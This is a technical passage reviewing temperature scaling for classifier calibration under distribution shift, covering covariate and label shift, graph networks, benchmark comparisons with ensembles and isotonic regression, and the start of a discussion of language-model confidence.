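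Some covariate shifts are harmless, however. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026), this happens exactly when the inputs that share a score have the same average true probability in the old data and the new. In the paper's example, the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution whose centre moves from $-0.5$ to $+0.5$. The model's probability for one class is $1 - 0.25x^2$ and the true probability is $1 - 0.5|x|$. Inputs of $1$ and $-1$ both have a score of 0.75 and a true probability of 0.5. The shift changes how often each of them occurs, but the model remains too confident by exactly 0.25 at that score, so a correction fitted before the shift would still be right.

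Checking this condition requires knowing the true probabilities, which can't be determined from unlabelled data. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that without further assumptions, labelled old data and unlabelled new data are not enough to guarantee good calibration on the new data. In their proof, the new data consist of a single repeated input whose label is positive with probability either 1/4 or 3/4. The unlabelled data look identical in both cases, so whatever probability a method predicts is wrong by at least 1/4 in one of them.

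Labelled data from several sources allow a partial check. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical classifier that gives some patients a 90% chance of illness. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95% are. With equal numbers from each hospital, the pooled data would look perfectly calibrated at this score, but the best temperatures for these patients are 1.27 in the first hospital and 0.75 in the second. Wald and colleagues suspect that such a classifier relies on features whose link to the disease varies between hospitals, such as technicians' marks on X-rays.

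They also prove that a two-class model's scores can be remapped to be calibrated in every hospital if and only if the relation of label to score is the same in all of them. For a linear classifier on Gaussian features, they prove that a classifier calibrated in every hospital must ignore the unstable features, provided that there are more than twice as many hospitals as unstable features and the hospitals differ enough. Such a classifier will also be calibrated in new hospitals of the same kind. Real networks have no such guarantee, but if temperatures fitted at different sites differ widely, that is a clear warning against using the pooled temperature at a new site.

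Multicalibration is a stronger form of calibration that requires the probabilities to be right within many groups of inputs at once. A model multicalibrated for the two kinds of image above would give them confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and it would stay calibrated if the mix changed. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends this guarantee to covariate shifts in general, provided the groups are rich enough to describe the shift. If the relation between input and label changes too, the groups must depend on the label as well as the input, according to *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024). A single temperature can't provide multicalibration because it is the same for every group.

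### A shift that a new temperature corrects exactly

In the cases so far, the best temperature is a compromise or depends on a hidden mix of inputs. There is a simple model in which the shift has an exact remedy. Let two equally common classes have a single feature $x$ that follows a Gaussian distribution centred on $+m$ for one class and $-m$ for the other, with variance $v$. The log-odds of the first class are

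$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \frac{(x+m)^2 - (x-m)^2}{2v} = \frac{2mx}{v}$$

Suppose a model has learned this formula exactly, so its log-odds are $z = 2mx/v$ and its best temperature is 1. The centres then move to $\pm m'$ and the variance changes to $v'$. The true log-odds become $2m'x/v'$, which can be written as

$$kz, \quad \text{with} \quad k = \frac{m'/v'}{m/v}$$

The model is wrong by the same factor on every input. Dividing its log-odds by $T = 1/k$ makes all its probabilities right again. If $k$ is below 1 the model has become overconfident, and if $k$ is above 1 it has become underconfident. These are some of the possibilities, starting from $m = 1$ and $v = 1$:

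| Change | $m'$ | $v'$ | Best $T$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Noise variance doubles | 1 | 2 | 2 | 76% |
| Noise variance halves | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 92% |
| Every input doubles | 2 | 4 | 2 | 84% |
| $m$ and $v$ both halve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 76% |
| $m$ halves, $v$ falls to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 79% |

Extra noise makes the model overconfident. The shift in the last row also lowers accuracy but leaves the model underconfident. In the row above it, accuracy drops by 8 points and the old temperature is still exactly right.

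Only halving both $m$ and $v$ is a covariate shift in the strict sense. It leaves $m/v$ unchanged, so the probability of each class at a given $x$ stays the same and the old temperature still fits. The other shifts in the table change that probability, but they aren't label shifts either, because the classes remain equally common.

The result depends on the two centres staying at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. If both move by the same amount $c$, perhaps because a sensor has drifted, the true log-odds become $z - 2mc/v$. A temperature cannot make this correction, because it only rescales $z$ and cannot subtract a constant.

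### The same calculation for graph networks

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, applies this calculation to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. A graph neural network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. How much this helps depends on the graph's homophily $h$, the share of links that join two nodes of the same class.

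Bahi assumes two classes whose features centre on $+r$ and $-r$ with noise variance $s^2$, and a model that averages the features of a node's $d$ neighbours. For a node of the first class, a neighbour contributes $+r$ with probability $h$ and $-r$ otherwise. The average therefore has mean $(2h-1)r$ and variance $(4h(1-h)r^2 + s^2)/d$. If the model is calibrated on a graph with homophily $h$ and meets one with homophily $h'$, putting these values into the formula for $k$ gives

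$$k = \frac{(2h'-1)\,(1 + 4h(1-h)\rho)}{(2h-1)\,(1 + 4h'(1-h')\rho)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{r^2}{s^2}$$

The best temperature does not depend on the number of neighbours, provided there are enough for their average to be close to Gaussian. With $h = 0.8$ and $\rho = 1$, the best temperature is 2.33 if $h$ falls to $h' = 0.65$ and 0.62 if it rises to $h' = 0.9$. At $h' = 0.5$ the neighbours carry no information about the class, so the best temperature is infinite. Below 0.5, $k$ is negative and the model is wrong more often than right, which no positive temperature can correct.

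Bahi compared the formula's predictions with the oracle temperature on simulated graphs over a grid of homophilies and noise levels. The oracle temperature is the one a practitioner would choose with labels from the shifted data. The predicted and oracle temperatures had a correlation of 0.99 and differed by 0.11 on average, with temperatures ranging from roughly 0.5 to 3. The simulated graphs follow the theory's assumptions, so this result confirms the algebra and shows that a moderate number of neighbours (about 20) is enough. It doesn't show how well real graphs fit those assumptions.

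For that, Bahi added noise to the features of five real graphs and measured the ECE with no scaling, with a temperature fitted before the shift, and with the oracle temperature:

| Graph | Homophily | No scaling | Temperature from before the shift | Oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.05 | 14.5% | 20.6% | 2.2% |
| amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 8.5% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| tolokers | 0.59 | 13.2% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
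| minesweeper | 0.68 | 12.3% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| questions | 0.84 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

A single temperature was enough on every graph, but on four of the five it differed from the one fitted beforehand. On roman-empire, using the old temperature was worse than using none. Rewiring the links instead of adding noise gave similar results, and the oracle temperature kept the ECE at or below 3% on all five graphs.

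The added noise changes how likely each class is for a given observed feature, so it isn't a covariate shift by the usual definition, although Bahi calls it one. In the theory, extra noise can only push a calibrated model towards overconfidence. As the noise grew on the real graphs, average confidence minus accuracy rose from $-7$ to $+57$ points on roman-empire and from $+7$ to $+29$ on minesweeper.

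Bahi proves that under a uniform shift, where one $k$ applies to every node, $T = 1/k$ gives the lowest possible expected NLL, so giving nodes different temperatures can only raise it. Several calibration methods for graphs fit a temperature per node, and by this argument they can help only if the shift affects some nodes more than others. Real shifts are rarely uniform, so these methods may still help in many cases. The proof also assumes Gaussian features and a linear classifier. Bahi expects the formulas to hold only qualitatively for deep networks, and to be least informative when accuracy is close to chance.

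### Changes in class frequencies

Label shift, in which only the class frequencies change, calls for a different kind of correction. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of each class by the change in its prior odds. On the log scale, with $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for the old and new frequency of the positive class,

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \log\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

The same constant applies to every input. In the earlier example, the share of patients who are ill falls from one half to one in ten, so the constant is $-2.20$. A patient with an 80% chance of illness under the old frequencies has log-odds of 1.39. Adding the constant gives the correct new log-odds of $-0.81$, or a 31% chance. A positive temperature can't change the sign of the log-odds, so even an infinite one would only lower this patient's predicted chance to 50%.

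Other patients need different temperatures. Log-odds of 4 should become 1.80, which takes a temperature of 2.2. Log-odds of $-2$ should become $-4.20$, which takes a temperature of 0.48. Log-odds of exactly zero should become $-2.20$, but they stay at zero at any temperature.

The temperature can even appear to need no adjustment when the probabilities are badly wrong. In the Gaussian model the two classes are mirror images, so the log-odds in favour of the true class have the same distribution in both. The average NLL at any temperature is therefore the same whatever the class frequencies, and the best $T$ stays at 1. The confidence in the predicted class also remains perfectly calibrated, so an ECE computed from the top class would be zero. Yet among predictions made at 80% confidence, those of illness are now right only 31% of the time and those of health 97% of the time. Their overall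 accuracy is still 80% because 74% of them are predictions of health.

With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency $q_k$ to its old frequency $p_k$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the same as adding $\log(q_k/p_k)$ to logit $k$. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, recommend a variant of temperature scaling with one additive constant per class. For two classes, it is the same as Platt scaling. They found that ordinary temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 left the average predictions noticeably further from the true class proportions than this variant did, even on test data from the same distribution as the validation set. Such errors matter more when the model's outputs are then used to estimate new class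 frequencies. The variant's constants are fitted to the old data, so they don't account for a label shift, and correcting for one still requires the new frequencies.

### Harder data and higher temperatures

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, offer a simpler account, in which the data mainly change in difficulty. They define a dataset's difficulty for a given model as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of right ones, so it depends only on accuracy. Shifted data are usually harder than the validation set, so they usually need a higher temperature.

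The slope of the NLL explains why. When a prediction is right, the true class has the largest logit, so the model's expected logit can't exceed it. Right predictions therefore favour a lower temperature. At the fitted temperature the slope is zero, which means that the wrong predictions, taken together, favour a higher one by the same amount. If more wrong predictions of the same kind arrive, they tip the balance and the best temperature goes up. In the earlier example of a two-class model with log-odds of 4 on every input, the best temperature is

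$$T = \frac{4}{\ln(N_{\text{right}}/N_{\text{wrong}})},$$

which rises from 1.82 at 90% accuracy to 4.72 at 70%.

To test the idea, Zou and colleagues took a set of ImageNet images on which a ResNet-152 made 0.27 wrong predictions for each right one, an accuracy of about 79%. They selected images from it to build easier and harder sets, fitted a temperature to each, and measured the ECE on ordinary ImageNet test images. Calibration was good when a set's difficulty was close to that of the original set, and worsened as the difficulty moved away from it. They later used the idea to blend a correction fitted to easy data with one fitted to hard data.

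Selecting images this way changes the ratio of wrong to right predictions but leaves the logits within each group unchanged. A real shift usually changes the logits as well, and then accuracy doesn't determine the best temperature. In the Gaussian model, the best temperature at 76% accuracy is 2 if the noise variance has doubled and 1 if $m$ and $v$ have both halved. In the mixture at the start, the inputs with 88% accuracy need a lower temperature than those with 90%. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between two datasets involves many factors besides difficulty.

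What matters is whether confidence falls along with accuracy. Afrin and Shihab make this precise with a lower bound, which they derive for language models that grade other models' answers. Applied to a classifier, the bound says that the average gap between confidence and accuracy over all confidence levels is at least

$$|\text{overall accuracy} - \text{average confidence}|$$

When average confidence equals accuracy on the validation set, a later gap between them gives a lower bound on the calibration error. If accuracy drops by 20 points and average confidence drops by 5, the calibration error is at least 15 points. If both drop by 20, the lower bound is zero, and the model may or may not be calibrated.

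Their counterexample shows that such averages can stay the same while calibration changes a lot. A perfectly calibrated grader gives half the answers a 1/4 chance of being correct and the other half a 3/4 chance. On a second task, it again gives each score half the time and half the answers are still correct, but 3/4 of the answers scored at 1/4 are now correct, and only 1/4 of those scored at 3/4 are. The calibration error rises from 0 to 1/2, although the average score and the share of correct answers haven't changed. In 448 transfers between real tasks, the change in the share of correct answers had a correlation of only 0.25 (95% interval $-0.09$ to $0.55$) with the effect of a transferred correction on the Brier score. This experiment doesn't directly test the difficulty account, because the share of correct answers doesn't measure how often the grader judges answers correctly.

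The account is still a useful rule of thumb for a common case, a network whose confidence hardly falls as its inputs get worse. In that case it predicts the direction of the error, but not the size of the correction unless the logits are known to behave as they did before.

### Inputs that belong to no class

All of this assumes that each input has a correct label among the model's classes. For an input from outside those classes, the NLL can't be computed because there is no true class, and the equation that determines the temperature is missing a term. Such inputs have no best temperature, even with unlimited data.

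One could still choose a target for predictions on unfamiliar inputs. If the target is a uniform distribution over the classes, the best temperature is infinite, which would also make every prediction on familiar inputs uniform. If every prediction on an unfamiliar input counts as an error, the right confidence is zero, which no temperature can reach because the top class of a softmax over $K$ classes always has a probability of at least $1/K$.

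Any finite temperature is a compromise that depends on how many foreign inputs arrive, and it can't separate those inputs from familiar ones. If photographs of a house number and a ship get the same logits, they will have the same confidence at every temperature. With two classes, scaling never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so a foreign input with larger log-odds than a familiar one will still have the higher confidence at any finite $T$. The risk is considerable because the logits of many networks keep growing as inputs move away from the training data.

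## Tests of temperature scaling on shifted data

In theory, a temperature fitted on validation data can be too high, too low or exactly right for other data. Most experiments on which of these usually happens follow the design of a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, who fitted a temperature on ordinary validation data and then tested it on data they had altered by increasing amounts.

### The 2019 benchmark

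Their main tests used these data and shifts:

- MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which they rotated or moved sideways.
- CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, with 16 kinds of distortion (Gaussian blur, for example) at five levels of intensity. This makes 80 altered versions of each test set.
- Posts from 20 newsgroups. The network learned ten of the topics and then received posts on the other ten.
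- Ad-click data from the company Criteo, 37 million examples with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. They replaced each categorical value with a random one at a fixed rate, to imitate codes that come and go over time.

The methods compared with temperature scaling all average over several predictions. The ensembles consist of ten networks trained from different random starting points. Dropout switches off random units and averages many passes through one network. Variational inference learns a distribution over the weights and averages predictions over weights drawn from it. Versions that need less computation apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. None of these methods used temperature scaling.

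The appendix gives the ECE over all the altered versions of a test set. Each cell below holds the median and then the upper quartile, which reflects the more damaging shifts:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7%, 28.8% | 10.2%, 16.4% | 9.7%, 13.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9%, 18.0% | 7.2%, 12.9% | 11.3%, 14.9% |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6%, 29.2% | 7.1%, 12.3% | 10.0%, 13.6% |
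| Dropout | 3.4%, 17.4% | 4.3%, 10.9% | 8.5%, 11.6% |
| Variational inference | 6.4%, 18.7% | – | 25.4%, 25.4% |
| Ensemble | 3.7%, 11.0% | 3.2%, 5.3% | 10.0%, 14.1% |

On distorted photographs, the temperature tuned on unshifted validation data reduced median ECE by 61% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on ImageNet, compared with no temperature scaling. At the upper quartile the reductions were smaller, 38% and 21%, and the ensembles had much lower ECE. On the mildest distortions of CIFAR-10, temperature scaling did better than the ensemble, with a lower-quartile ECE of 2.2% against 3.1%.

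The ranking by median NLL is the same. On CIFAR-10, the median was 1.12 without correction, 0.87 with temperature scaling and 0.65 for the ensemble. On ImageNet, temperature scaling only lowered it from 2.91 to 2.84, while the ensemble reached 2.45. The ensembles' advantage comes partly from accuracy, since they also made the fewest mistakes on distorted images.

An ensemble can become less confident on the particular inputs where its networks disagree, which a single temperature can't do. If two networks both give "ship" a probability of 0.95, so does their average, but if one gives 0.95 to "ship" and the other 0.95 to "truck", neither class can average more than 0.5. An ensemble whose networks disagree more on distorted images therefore loses confidence on those images. Temperature scaling uses the logits of only one network, and if these stay large, so does the confidence. Ovadia and colleagues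 also checked whether the ensembles did better merely because they were bigger. Networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong distortion than the originals, and five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Running five networks still takes five times as much computation as running one, whereas a temperature adds almost none.

Nearly every other method had a better Brier score than temperature scaling on rotated and shifted digits. Variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but the best by a wide margin under strong shift. That ranking did not hold on the other datasets, and variational inference was hard to get working on larger ones.

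### When the old temperature does harm

On the ad clicks, all three quartiles of ECE were higher with temperature scaling than with no correction (the median was 11.3% against 9.7%). The NLL and Brier score were also worse, though the differences are modest.

Under shift, the uncorrected click model had a median NLL of 0.79, and temperature scaling raised the NLL to 0.83. An infinite temperature would have done better, because it makes every prediction 50%, which gives a two-class model an NLL of 0.69. Since the NLL is convex in the inverse temperature, any temperature above 1 would also have improved on the uncorrected model. So if both figures come from the same network, the fitted temperature was below 1. The network was presumably a little underconfident on validation data, so temperature scaling sharpened its predictions, although softening them would have helped once the features became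 unreliable.

None of the methods did well on this task. About a quarter of the examples are positive, and a model that ignores its input and always predicts 25% has an NLL of about 0.56. Only the ensemble beat that at the median shift, with an NLL of 0.55.

### Satellite images under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on current models. They froze 16 image encoders and trained a linear classifier on top of each. Eight were geospatial foundation models, which learn general features from large collections of satellite or aerial images. Seven had been trained on everyday photographs, and one used random features. For each of four classification datasets, they fitted the temperature on 400 clean labelled images. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

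Cloud at severity 3 cut average accuracy from 84% to 34%. The geospatial models' average ECE was about 3% on clean images. Under cloud it was 40.0% without temperature scaling and 40.3% with it. For the encoders trained on everyday photographs, average ECE under cloud was 24.1% without temperature scaling and 25.1% with it. Temperature scaling had improved calibration on clean images, but the error there was already small, so most of the fitted temperatures can't have been far from 1 and would make little difference to an ECE of 40%.

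At severity 3 the temperature raised the ECE for ten of the 16 encoders and lowered it for six. Swin-Tiny and Prithvi had the worst calibration on clean images, with ECEs of 6.4% and 6.2%. The temperature raised Swin-Tiny's ECE by 6.9 points and lowered Prithvi's by 6.6 at severity 3. The most likely explanation is that Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images and got a temperature below 1, while Prithvi was overconfident and got one above 1. Before the correction, Swin-Tiny had been the best calibrated of all the encoders under this much cloud, with an ECE of 9%.

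Ensembles helped less here than in 2019. Averaging five linear classifiers lowered the ECE at severity 3 by about 2 points. All five shared one frozen encoder, which probably made their predictions vary much less than those of separately trained networks. Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that predicts a distribution over functions, in place of the linear classifier. It roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%.

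The cloud is physically motivated but still simulated, and at severity 5 accuracy fell to 15%. Few users would keep relying on a classifier that inaccurate, however well calibrated it was. The result at severity 1 or 2 matters more in practice, and there too a temperature tuned on clean data made little difference on average.

### How the NLL can improve while the ECE gets worse

On average over the 16 encoders, temperature scaling slightly worsened the ECE but improved the NLL. At cloud severity 3, the ECE rose by 0.6 points and the NLL fell by 0.20. At severity 5, the ECE rose by 1.0 point and the NLL fell by 0.31.

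Most of this contradiction comes from averaging. Prithvi's NLL fell by 3.28 at severity 3, while the average change for the other 15 encoders was $+0.004$. The two scores moved in the same direction for 14 of the 16 encoders. One very overconfident model can determine the average NLL, so it helps to look at the individual values before pooling them.

The two scores can also disagree within a single model, as in the earlier comparison of fitting criteria, and very confident mistakes make the conflict sharper. Suppose that after a shift a two-class model has log-odds of 10 on half its inputs and is right on only 60% of them. On the other half it has log-odds of 1 and is right on 73.1%, exactly as often as its confidence implies. A temperature of 2 has these effects:

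| | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first half (60% right) | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| Confidence, second half (73.1% right) | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| NLL | 2.29 | 1.31 |
| ECE | 20.0% | 25.1% |

In the first half, the probability of the true class on a wrong prediction rises from about 0.00005 to 0.007, which lowers the log loss on each mistake from about 10 to 5. On the ECE's linear scale, the same change is an improvement of only 0.7 points, while temperature scaling creates 10.9 points of underconfidence in the second half. Both scores are correct. The model's probabilities are less extreme when it is wrong, but its confidence is barely closer to its accuracy in the first half and is now too low in the second, where it was well calibrated before.

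Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, observed the same conflict without any shift. They trained a small network to choose a temperature for each ImageNet image from the gap between its two largest logits. When they trained it to minimise the NLL, this loss fell throughout 80 epochs, but the ECE was lowest around epoch 30 and had risen 8% (in relative terms) by the end. They conclude that calibration methods should instead minimise a smoothed version of the ECE. This objective suits users who need only the confidence in the top class.

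### Natural shifts

Experimenters can control the strength of simulated distortions, but real shifts may behave differently. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested both simulated and real shifts in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*. Their paper is about a new way to train networks, but it also reports the ECE with and without temperature scaling for a range of existing training methods.

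Three of their datasets contain natural shifts. Camelyon17 has tissue images, with and without tumours, from different hospitals. iWildCam has camera-trap photographs of animals from different places, and FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years. The other three are distorted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. The table compares ordinary training with mixup, which discourages very high confidence by training a network on blends of two images and their labels.

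| Shifted test data | Ordinary training, no scaling | Ordinary training, scaled | Mixup, no scaling | Mixup, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 12.2% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| iWildCam | 15.0% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| FMoW | 41.9% | 5.7% | 25.2% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 23.5% | 17.2% | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-100, distorted | 41.2% | 13.3% | 12.4% | 16.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, distorted | 25.8% | 36.2% | 11.8% | 16.8% |

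Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 17 of 18 cases across six training methods and these three naturally shifted datasets, often by a large factor.

The validation data may account for some of this. In Zhang and colleagues' iWildCam runs, accuracy was 60% to 64% on the validation images and 72% to 77% on the shifted test images. The lower validation accuracy suggests that the validation images probably came from different cameras than the training images, in which case the temperature was already fitted to shifted data. This would be a sensible way to choose a temperature, but it differs from fitting on data like the training set.

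A fourth natural shift comes from Office-Home, a dataset of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. With ordinary training, temperature scaling reduced the ECE on the unseen style from 36.5% to 15.1%, still well above the scaled ECE of 3.1% on the familiar styles. The other four training methods they tested on this dataset showed the same pattern.

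### How often it helps, and why

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on natural shifts, temperature scaling helped in 22 of 23 cases. On their distorted images, across nine training methods and three datasets, it lowered the ECE 14 times, raised it 12 times and left it unchanged once. In the satellite test at moderate cloud, it helped six times and hurt ten times. Ovadia and colleagues found that it helped on photographs and hurt on ad clicks at every quartile. So a temperature tuned before the shift often helps, but on simulated distortions it does so only about half the time.

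Much of the variation can be explained by whether temperature scaling raised or lowered confidence. The shifts in these tests nearly always made models overconfident. A network that is overconfident on validation data gets a temperature above 1, which usually still helps after the shift but rarely removes all of the overconfidence. A well-calibrated network gets a temperature near 1, which has almost no effect. An underconfident network gets a temperature below 1, which adds to the overconfidence caused by the shift.

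The results on distorted CIFAR-10 fit this explanation well. Scaling improved calibration after ordinary training, and the six methods it made worse were all meant to restrain confidence or improve calibration during training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with one such method, a variant of the focal loss, classified 22% of the distorted images correctly, and scaling raised its ECE from 15.4% to 47.6%. An error that large is hard to explain unless the temperature was well below 1. Testing the explanation more firmly would require the fitted temperatures as well as the scores.

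This suggests that a fitted temperature below 1 is a warning sign if the model is likely to be used on harder data, and that leaving the network slightly underconfident may be safer. Doing so makes calibration somewhat worse on familiar data, which matters more if a serious shift is unlikely.

### Comparison with isotonic regression

Temperature scaling may be fragile, but more flexible corrections can be more so. Virdee (2026), in *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared it with isotonic regression under four conditions within one dataset. Each condition was a controlled change to how the data arose. The table shows the change in Brier score from the uncorrected model, and the calibration slope after correction:

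| Condition | Brier change, temperature | Brier change, isotonic | Slope, temperature | Slope, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −0.0002 | +0.0267 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| C2 | −0.0030 | +0.0558 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| C3 | −0.0052 | −0.0037 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| C4 | −0.0074 | +0.0405 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The slope is the factor by which the corrected log-odds should still be multiplied, in a fit that also includes an intercept. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope of 0.76 means the predictions are still too extreme and need a further temperature of about 1.3. Isotonic regression gave slopes much further from 1 than temperature scaling did in every condition. This may be partly an artefact of the measure, because isotonic regression outputs exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of its range if the calibration labels there all agree, and those outputs have infinite log-odds. Temperature scaling also had better Brier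 scores in all four conditions, and the Brier score is not affected by infinite log-odds.

Virdee describes the analysis as pre-registered, but the claim is weak. The hypotheses dated from before the analysis "was finalized", and Virdee decided to separate the conditions after a first, pooled analysis had hidden a reversal in one of them. The Brier changes and slopes also have no confidence intervals, and the improvements from temperature scaling are tiny. The study does show that a flexible correction can do real damage within a single dataset, and that a pooled score can hide it.

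Temperature scaling is not the best correction for every kind of model. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) audits classifiers that predict which customers will leave a telephone company, without distribution shift. Isotonic regression was the best correction for four of the five models. Temperature scaling failed on ensembles of decision trees trained with extra weight on the rarer class. This weighting acts much like a label shift, which temperature scaling cannot correct.

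### Labels on which people disagree

The tests so far change the inputs and assume each one has one correct label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) examines a change in the labels instead. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 human judgements for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI contains 100 judgements for each sentence pair, on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Many of these pairs are ambiguous.

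Datasets usually keep only one label per example, often the majority vote. If 60% of people see a cat in a blurry image and 40% see a dog, the majority label is always "cat", and the NLL is lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of 1. If the validation label were the answer of one randomly chosen person, the expected NLL would be lowest at 0.6 and 0.4, because the NLL is a proper score. Temperature scaling can therefore handle disagreement in principle if the validation labels contain it, but majority voting removes it before the temperature is fitted.

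Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another, the oracle temperature, to half of the human judgements, then scored both on the other half. There were nine comparisons, three from image classifiers and six from three language classifiers that were each tested on two parts of ChaosNLI. The oracle temperature was higher in all nine. For the image classifiers, it was 1.26 to 1.32 times the single-label temperature, and using the single-label temperature instead worsened the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003. For the language classifiers, it was about 2.2 to 3.5 times the single-label temperature, and the Brier score worsened by 0.079 on average.

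The oracle minimises the same Brier score that measures the gap, so a positive gap was almost inevitable and only its size is informative. The language tests also differ from the validation data in more than human disagreement. On one part of ChaosNLI, the classifiers predicted the majority label correctly only 50% to 53% of the time. Measured against majority labels, the smallest classifier had an ECE of 24.1% with the ordinary temperature and 4.1% with the oracle. It was therefore much too confident even by the conventional standard, probably because the ambiguous pairs are harder than the validation data. The image results isolate the effect of disagreement better, and the effect there is small.

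### What makes a comparison fair

The 2019 comparison was between a single network with a tuned temperature and ensembles without one. The ensembles' better results are more convincing because they had no temperature scaling, but the comparison leaves open how scaled ensembles would have done. Averaging also lowers confidence by itself, because the top probability of an average can't exceed the average of the members' top probabilities. Some of an ensemble's gain in ECE may therefore come from lower confidence, which a higher temperature could provide with less compute. Roschewitz and colleagues found on eight tasks with natural shifts that scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift than scaling the average.

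The opposite mistake is to compare a new method with an unscaled ordinary network, because the method's apparent advantage may come only from a different default scale for the logits. On iWildCam, mixup has an ECE of 3.5% and ordinary training 15.0%, but ordinary training is slightly better calibrated once each has its own temperature. The order also reverses on distorted CIFAR-10, where mixup has an ECE of 14.8% and ordinary training 23.5% before scaling, and 17.8% and 17.2% after it.

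The remedy is to give every method its own best temperature, but under shift there are two candidates. One is the temperature $T_{\text{val}}$ from the validation data, and the other is the oracle temperature $T^*$ from the shifted data. A method's NLL on the shifted data splits into

$$L(T_{\text{val}}) = L(T^*) + \bigl[L(T_{\text{val}}) - L(T^*)\bigr].$$

The first term is the NLL at the right temperature for the new data, and the bracket is the increase caused by using an outdated one. In the earlier example of a model that receives only inputs with log-odds of 2, the NLL of 0.44 consists of 0.37 and an increase of 0.07. A user who will have no labels from the new data should compare methods on the whole sum, while a researcher who wants to know whether a method improves anything beyond the scale should compare the first terms.

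Methods are especially easy to misjudge on inputs that belong to none of the model's classes. When Ovadia and colleagues showed house numbers to the CIFAR-10 networks, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of all the methods. High entropy is desirable on such images, but a higher temperature raises it on familiar images too, so an infinite temperature would score best by this measure alone. On the newsgroup posts about unfamiliar topics, temperature scaling did not noticeably raise uncertainty, whereas the ensembles were consistently less certain there than on familiar topics.

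Accuracy above a fixed confidence threshold has a similar weakness, because softening moves doubtful predictions below the threshold without making the model better at recognising them. Ovadia and colleagues used this measure on bacterial DNA from ten known classes and 60 unknown ones. Even for the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

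A fairer test fixes the share of predictions to discard. Lehmann and colleagues removed the least confident 10% and measured the gain in accuracy on the rest, which depends only on how the predictions are ranked by confidence. As corruption became more severe, the gain shrank to nothing, and for a few encoders it turned slightly negative. Temperature changes that ranking only incidentally, if at all, so there is little reason to expect that a better-chosen temperature would have restored the gain.

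## Temperature scaling of language models across tasks

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary, and dividing those logits by a temperature works as it does for images. But users want to know whether an answer is right, and an answer can contain many tokens. They also apply one model to hundreds of tasks, so a temperature fitted on one task is soon used under distribution shift.

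### Which probability to calibrate

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. The prompt labels the options with letters, and a softmax over the logits of those letters gives an ordinary classifier over the options. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models, trained only to predict text, were well calibrated in this format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

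For free-form answers, Kadavath and colleagues let the model write an answer and then asked it, in a second prompt, whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence. This turns any question into a two-class problem. Calibration was poor unless the prompt included worked examples.

A third approach calibrates confidence in the meaning of an answer, since the probability of one exact wording is not very informative when many wordings mean the same thing. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, sample several answers to each question and use a second model to group those that mean the same. In the simplest version, if seven out of ten answers name Shylock, the confidence in Shylock is 70%.

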